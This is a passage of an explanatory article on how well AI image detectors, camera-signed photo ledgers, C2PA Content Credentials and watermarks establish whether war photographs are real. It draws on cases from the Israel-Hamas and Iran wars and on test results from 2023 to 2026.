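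Users of the message board 4chan also circulated a version of the photograph with a puppy in place of the body and presented it as the original, which seemed to support the false verdict. Logically Facts' *Generative AI and misinformation on the Israel-Hamas digital frontline* recounts that Farid's team examined the lines, shading and light in both pictures and found that the puppy version was the generated one.

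On X, AI or Not changed its finding to "inconclusive" because, it said, someone had compressed the image and altered it to obscure identifying details. The company also refined the detector. This error would have been hard to predict from Bellingcat's test a month earlier, in which the tool recognised six of seven compressed real photographs as real and was undecided about the seventh.

The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, pointed out that the site already carried a warning that it was a research preview and "may produce inaccurate results". A screenshot of a verdict can easily omit that warning. On X, users attached competing notes to posts of the photograph, and Poynter described one that wrongly called it AI-generated and later disappeared. The OECD's *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), a machine-written entry in a database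 of AI incidents, still describes the image as "confirmed as fake by detection tools".

It is unclear whether Doronichev still led the product that week, because Decential gave no exact day for Kvitnitsky's takeover that October. 404 Media described AI or Not as a product of Optic, which doesn't settle the question. Kvitnitsky answered The New York Times as chief executive. Doronichev had launched the tool and publicised it for the previous seven months, so the episode is a fair test of his idea even if he had just handed over the job.

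Kvitnitsky told the newspaper that the team had asked themselves, "are we causing more confusion, more chaos?" They decided to keep the service running and to work on showing users which parts of a picture looked suspicious. He told Decential that use of the tool had risen a hundredfold since the war began. With that many more checks, even a low error rate would regularly produce false verdicts that people could post.

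### The tests of 2026

In early 2026, Thompson reported in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* on more than 1,000 scans The New York Times had done with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many of the tools recognised a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as AI-generated. They had more trouble with a picture of a fictional seaside port, and most missed AI alterations to real photographs. Overall they did better on real images than on fakes, whereas AI or Not had done better on fakes in 2024.

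Thompson gave no separate score for AI or Not, but its public model missed some of the fakes. Kvitnitsky replied that the company's newest model identified them correctly. This is weaker evidence than a pass in the original test, because the company already knew the answers. He expected the contest between generators and detectors to continue "for the foreseeable future".

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published results for each tool in May. Blachez and colleagues took 15 authentic images of the US-Iran war from credible sources and made two AI-edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike or changing a flag. They counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

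| Tool | Real images flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 of 15, also given as 73% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |

AI or Not had arguably the best balance of the five. It was the only tool to catch every heavy edit, and it wrongly flagged one real image. Kvitnitsky said that low image quality could sometimes cause a false positive, much as the company had said about the charred body in 2023. But the test was too small to show that the tool has improved on the 24% false positive rate that Ha and colleagues measured on art, because one error in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%.

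The light edits are hard to classify. An AI program had processed those files, so flagging them was technically correct, but the events in them were real. A reader who sees "AI-generated" will probably conclude that the event never happened. The tools use different rules for such cases, and users aren't told what those rules are. On 35 of the 45 images, at least one tool gave a different result from the others, so running a picture through several detectors would often leave a user unsure whether it was real.

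Newer tools make mistakes too. *Sto odsto čovek*, a Serbian article from November 2026 on AI detectors as judges, reports on a week-long trial that the New York Times columnist Brian Chen ran in August. In that trial, the detector Pangram made no errors on about fifty texts but labelled three of 21 fake photographs authentic.

### False proof in the Iran war

Opponents posted a Hive result that gave the 2026 Netanyahu café video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues compared the clip with other pictures of the café and confirmed that it was authentic. Someone appeared to have applied a filter or small edit that blurred the background, which may have triggered the score. Hive had flagged none of the 15 real images in the researchers' test, so even a detector that rarely flags real images can produce a misleading score that helps spread a rumour.

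Some accusers made mistakes without using a detector. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, by anlen and Alimardani (2026) of the human rights group WITNESS, examines the false accusation over The New York Times' photograph of a crowd in Tehran. An X account calling itself a research institute posted an error level analysis, which resaves a JPEG and maps how much each area changes. Uneven changes can indicate editing, but the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so the result reflected the screenshot's own compression. The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

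In another case, the analysis itself was probably fake. Erfan Kouchari had photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. A user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, as evidence that the photographs were very likely AI-generated. Two specialists told anlen and Alimardani that the heatmaps did not look like real forensic output, and one believed AI had made them.

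A more accurate detector would not have prevented either accusation. Kouchari published his unedited photographs beside the edited ones but wrote that even the raw files would not convince his accusers. He later deleted the post. Stronger evidence came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position.

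## Detecting fakes or certifying real images

The main alternative to examining suspicious images later is certifying real ones from the start. If Kouchari's camera had signed his pictures of Niloofar Square as he took them, he could have published evidence that the files came from a camera. His accusers might still have rejected it, but they would have had to explain the signature. Doronichev backed both approaches, and in his 2023 interview with Decential he proposed a permanent record of every photograph as the long-term solution.

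### The case for detection

A detector doesn't need help from whoever made the file, which matters because propagandists won't label their own fakes and can choose a generator that adds no hidden mark. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *From the darkroom to generative AI*, Hany Farid said his group's forensic techniques work without watermarks or signatures. These techniques can also be used on the enormous number of pictures already online. Nvidia took the same approach in a video detector for newsrooms, which looks for statistical traces in each frame, regardless of which generator made the video. The European Broadcasting Union's news service had mixed results with the demo (EBU, 2026).

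The usual objection to detection is that generators keep changing. "It's an arms race," Kevin Guo, chief executive of Hive, told Alcantara in April 2023. He said Hive had to update its models each time the generators' makers updated theirs. Doronichev's interest in a ledger suggests that he didn't expect detection to be enough in the long run, though he made no forecast about the race in the same article.

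His successor, Kvitnitsky, told Kertai that AI or Not scans online content automatically so it can update its models quickly when new AI tools appear. That shortens the delay, but somebody making a fake can still run it through public detectors and post only a version that passes. The fake is likely to become easier to detect later, because the posted file stays the same while detectors improve. That helps a court or a historian who can wait, but usually not a reader deciding whether to share a war photograph.

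### Whether the race is unwinnable

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, give a short proof that detection has a limit. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of a picture *x* among real images, and *q*(*x*) its density among a generator's images. If half the pictures are real, the best possible detector chooses whichever density is higher, and its accuracy is

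best accuracy = ½ ∫ max{*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)} d*x*

This equals 1 if the two kinds of picture never overlap. If *q* matches *p* exactly, it equals ½, and the detector does no better than a coin toss. If real and fake pictures are not equally common, the detector does best against a perfect generator by always guessing the more common kind.

The proof is correct, but it assumes a perfect generator and doesn't show that anybody will build one. Such a generator would have to reproduce every statistical regularity of real photographs, including the noise from a camera's sensor. Aczel and colleagues think detectors will probably lose eventually, but the proof doesn't establish that.

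Detection could still fail in practice long before generators are perfect. Compressing or shrinking every picture, real or fake, can narrow the gap between *p* and *q* but never widen it. Social networks do this to billions of files, so even the best possible detector has less information to use after an upload.

To find out when detection is hardest, Aczel and colleagues took 19 collections of images and trained the same type of generator on each. They then trained six kinds of detector to separate the real pictures from the generated ones, repeating each experiment five times. They estimated each collection's complexity by how much PNG compression shrank its files.

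Average accuracy was lowest, at 76.3%, for simple pictures of clothing, which the generator could copy almost perfectly. It was above 98% for skin lesions and satellite images, which were moderately complex. It was 84.8% for food photographs, because the real ones varied so much that the generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

But individual detectors differed widely from the averages. On the food photographs, a small network scored 57.7%, while a much larger one, already trained on other images and then fully retrained for the task, scored 99.9%. The small network had missed traces that the large one could detect. Across all 19 collections, the large detector scored between about 94% and 100%. Higher resolution also helped. In a separate experiment with medical scans, every detector did very well once the images reached 128 by 128 pixels.

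"Unwinnable" therefore describes the theoretical limit, while the best detector in the experiments easily told fake images from real ones. That detector had been trained on output from the exact generator it was tested on, an advantage that public tools often lack. The main experiments used modest generators and images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so they can't show whether detectors or generators are ahead among the commercial products of 2026.

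### Doronichev's photograph ledger

Doronichev asked Decential to imagine a blockchain with "every real image taken by a camera in one trustless ledger". iPhones, and eventually all other cameras, would record a cryptographic signature for each photograph. He described the idea in a few sentences, but the standard way to build it is well known.

1. The camera runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, *h*. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one.
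2. A chip in the camera signs *h* with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make it.
3. The camera sends the fingerprint and signature to the ledger, which adds the time. Many computers keep copies, so nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry.
4. A viewer's software calculates the fingerprint of a copy, looks it up and checks the signature.

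Storage would be manageable, because a common type of fingerprint takes 32 bytes and a billion of them would fit in 32 gigabytes. But problems arise when people edit and share the pictures.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a bombed bridge and her camera logs it in the ledger at 14:02. Anyone with the original file can confirm that her camera's key signed it and that it existed by then. Her editor crops out a parked car and saves a smaller version for the newspaper's website. The new file has a fingerprint that isn't in the ledger. The newspaper can fix this by signing a second entry that points to the first. A reader then posts a screenshot, and the social network compresses it again. Nobody signs those steps, so the picture most people see, like a fake, matches nothing in the ledger.

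A looser fingerprint, like the vectors Optic used to match NFTs, could match the screenshot to the original. But it could also match a doctored copy with a missile added, so someone would still have to compare the pictures. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that such fingerprints can help human investigators but can't support high-confidence verification and can be costly at scale.

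The camera can also sign a misleading picture. If someone photographs an AI image of a bridge on a good screen, the signature will be genuine even though the bridge may never have existed. Doronichev saw the same problem with blockchains. He told Decential that a blockchain protects the ledger record but "has nothing to do with the contents of the document itself", so another layer would have to determine whether the image was real, AI-generated or stolen. Optic was selling that layer, which gave him a commercial interest in the argument, but he was right that a ledger would still need it.

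Anyone who extracts a camera's private key can sign whatever they like. Microsoft's researchers say conventional offline cameras can't provide high-confidence results, and recommend a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that protects the key. If a key leaks, nobody can delete the false entries from a permanent ledger. The operator can only add a warning about the key, which helps only if viewers' software checks for it. Photographs logged before the leak could remain trustworthy because the ledger records their dates.

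A missing entry doesn't prove that a picture is fake, since the picture may be older than the system or come from a cheap phone that doesn't sign its photos. But the World Privacy Forum, which studies Content Credentials (the industry's version of signed records), warns that viewers may trust a picture less when it lacks them.

People who photograph abuses would face a more serious problem. Suppose the bridge picture also shows soldiers shooting civilians. If their commander obtains the original file, he can look up when the camera logged it and which key signed it. If each device has its own key, that key also links the picture to everything else the photographer has taken. Keeping names out of the ledger does little once police have seized the phone. Princeton DeCenter (2024) warns that provenance systems could unintentionally support state or commercial surveillance. Doronichev wanted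 to cover "every camera in the world". If the record can't be changed, a photographer could not withdraw a picture that had become dangerous.

Some companies have built smaller versions. Truepic's app checked photographs at capture and recorded them on a blockchain, according to Digital Trends. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenOrigins, a London start-up, had raised $4.5 million for similar software, which can also check newsrooms' archives. OpenOrigins' later phone app creates a record of each capture that people can share by link or QR code, according to IT Brief UK. These services cover only pictures from people who choose to use them, which avoids some of the privacy problem but leaves most photographs without a record.

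### Content Credentials

The most widely backed system, Content Credentials, attaches the record to the file instead. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Furze (2026) explains in *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?* that software creates and signs a list of statements, such as "photo taken with this camera" or "cropped and colour-corrected". Each later edit can add another signed record linked to the earlier ones. In the bridge example, the newspaper could crop the photograph and still preserve the record of its history.

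Camera makers have moved slowly from prototypes to products. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* lists work from 2020 to 2026 with Canon, Leica and Reuters, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone now signs its pictures. But signed images remain rare, so treating unsigned pictures as suspect would mean suspecting nearly all pictures. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, found C2PA records in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) it sampled by July 2026 (*C2PA content credentials*).

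The system's security is also in doubt. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues concluded that C2PA did not meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. In one case, the photographer Adam Horshack had got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but when Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image months later, an Adobe tool still showed the signature as valid. Another approved tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

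They could also change the date attached to a signature without the checking tools detecting the change. A public ledger would make that harder, which is a point in favour of Doronichev's design. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file.

The Pixel 10 Pro shows how privacy and security can conflict. It leaves the location outside the signed part of the file so a photographer can remove it without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues used this to insert a false location, which an approved tool then displayed. They recommend extra signatures that would allow safe removal. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026, but its April version addressed none of their concerns.

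### Watermarks and labels

AI companies can also mark their own output with an invisible watermark, a pattern that the generator hides in the pixels. In a simple version, a secret key determines tiny changes in brightness across the picture, and the company's detector checks whether those changes appear more often than they would by chance. Because the company chose the pattern, detecting it is easier than searching for traces that a generator leaves by accident. The watermark can also survive when a platform removes a file's metadata.

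Use of watermarks grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI began using SynthID, Google's watermark, and Meta introduced its own, called Content Seal. The EBU found that SynthID's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, and people have published tools that they say remove the mark. Reuters found in July that Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping could destroy it.

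These systems can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced images with both a valid C2PA record of human authorship and an AI watermark. Each check passed because neither used the other's result. Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, recommends linking the two so that a watermark can help recover a signed record that someone has removed. Its researchers also warn of attacks that make real pictures look synthetic. For instance, someone could use an AI editor to make a trivial change to a real photograph, then present the watermark as proof that the whole scene was fake.

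Most people will never check a file themselves, so they depend on platforms to display a label. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that five platforms had labelled only 169 of the 516 AI posts it had put on them. In a smaller audit in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's AI content, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 items.

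Part of the problem is that the companies write and read different information. IPTC (2026) explained that Meta's generator used an ordinary metadata field, which Instagram read and LinkedIn ignored. LinkedIn read C2PA records, which Instagram did not. Make Influence, a marketing company, says most major platforms also remove C2PA data when they recompress an upload, even if they first use it to add their own label. If someone then downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere, both the C2PA data and the label are lost.

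### The legal duty to label

Until 2026 much of this was voluntary. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people and organisations that publish deepfakes to label them clearly, and AI companies to mark generated content in a form that software can read. Companies with generators already on the market had to comply by 2 December, when fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover became possible (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

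The marking duty exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the input. The EU was still working on common technical standards on the day the December deadline passed, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Companies don't have to mark content that was already circulating before August (Cobalt, 2026), so many unmarked AI images will remain.

California's law, which took effect on the same day in August, requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector for their own content. Indicator and WITNESS checked thirteen companies that month. Seven appeared to have no such tool, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all of the company's images. The EU's December deadline is too recent to judge. Even if every commercial company complied, a propagandist could still run an open model privately and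 remove its marks.

### What a check can establish about one image

These methods can answer narrow questions about the bridge photograph's file, but none of them can show that the bridge was bombed on the date in the caption. A reader would need other evidence for that, such as a second photographer's pictures or a match with known buildings.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | What a negative or missing result means |
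|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | The file resembles AI output the detector has learned to recognise | Whether the detector is wrong, or AI made only a harmless edit | The picture may be real, or come from a new generator, or have lost its traces |
| Photograph ledger | A particular key signed this exact file by the recorded time | Whether someone misused the key or photographed a screen | The picture may be old, unsigned or slightly edited |
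| Content Credentials | The holder of a key signed this history, if the checking tool works properly | Whether the history is true, and whether unsigned parts have changed | The camera may not sign, or a platform may have removed the record |
| AI watermark | A particular company's software probably made or altered the picture | How much the software changed and whether the event happened | Another generator may have made it, or an edit may have damaged the mark |
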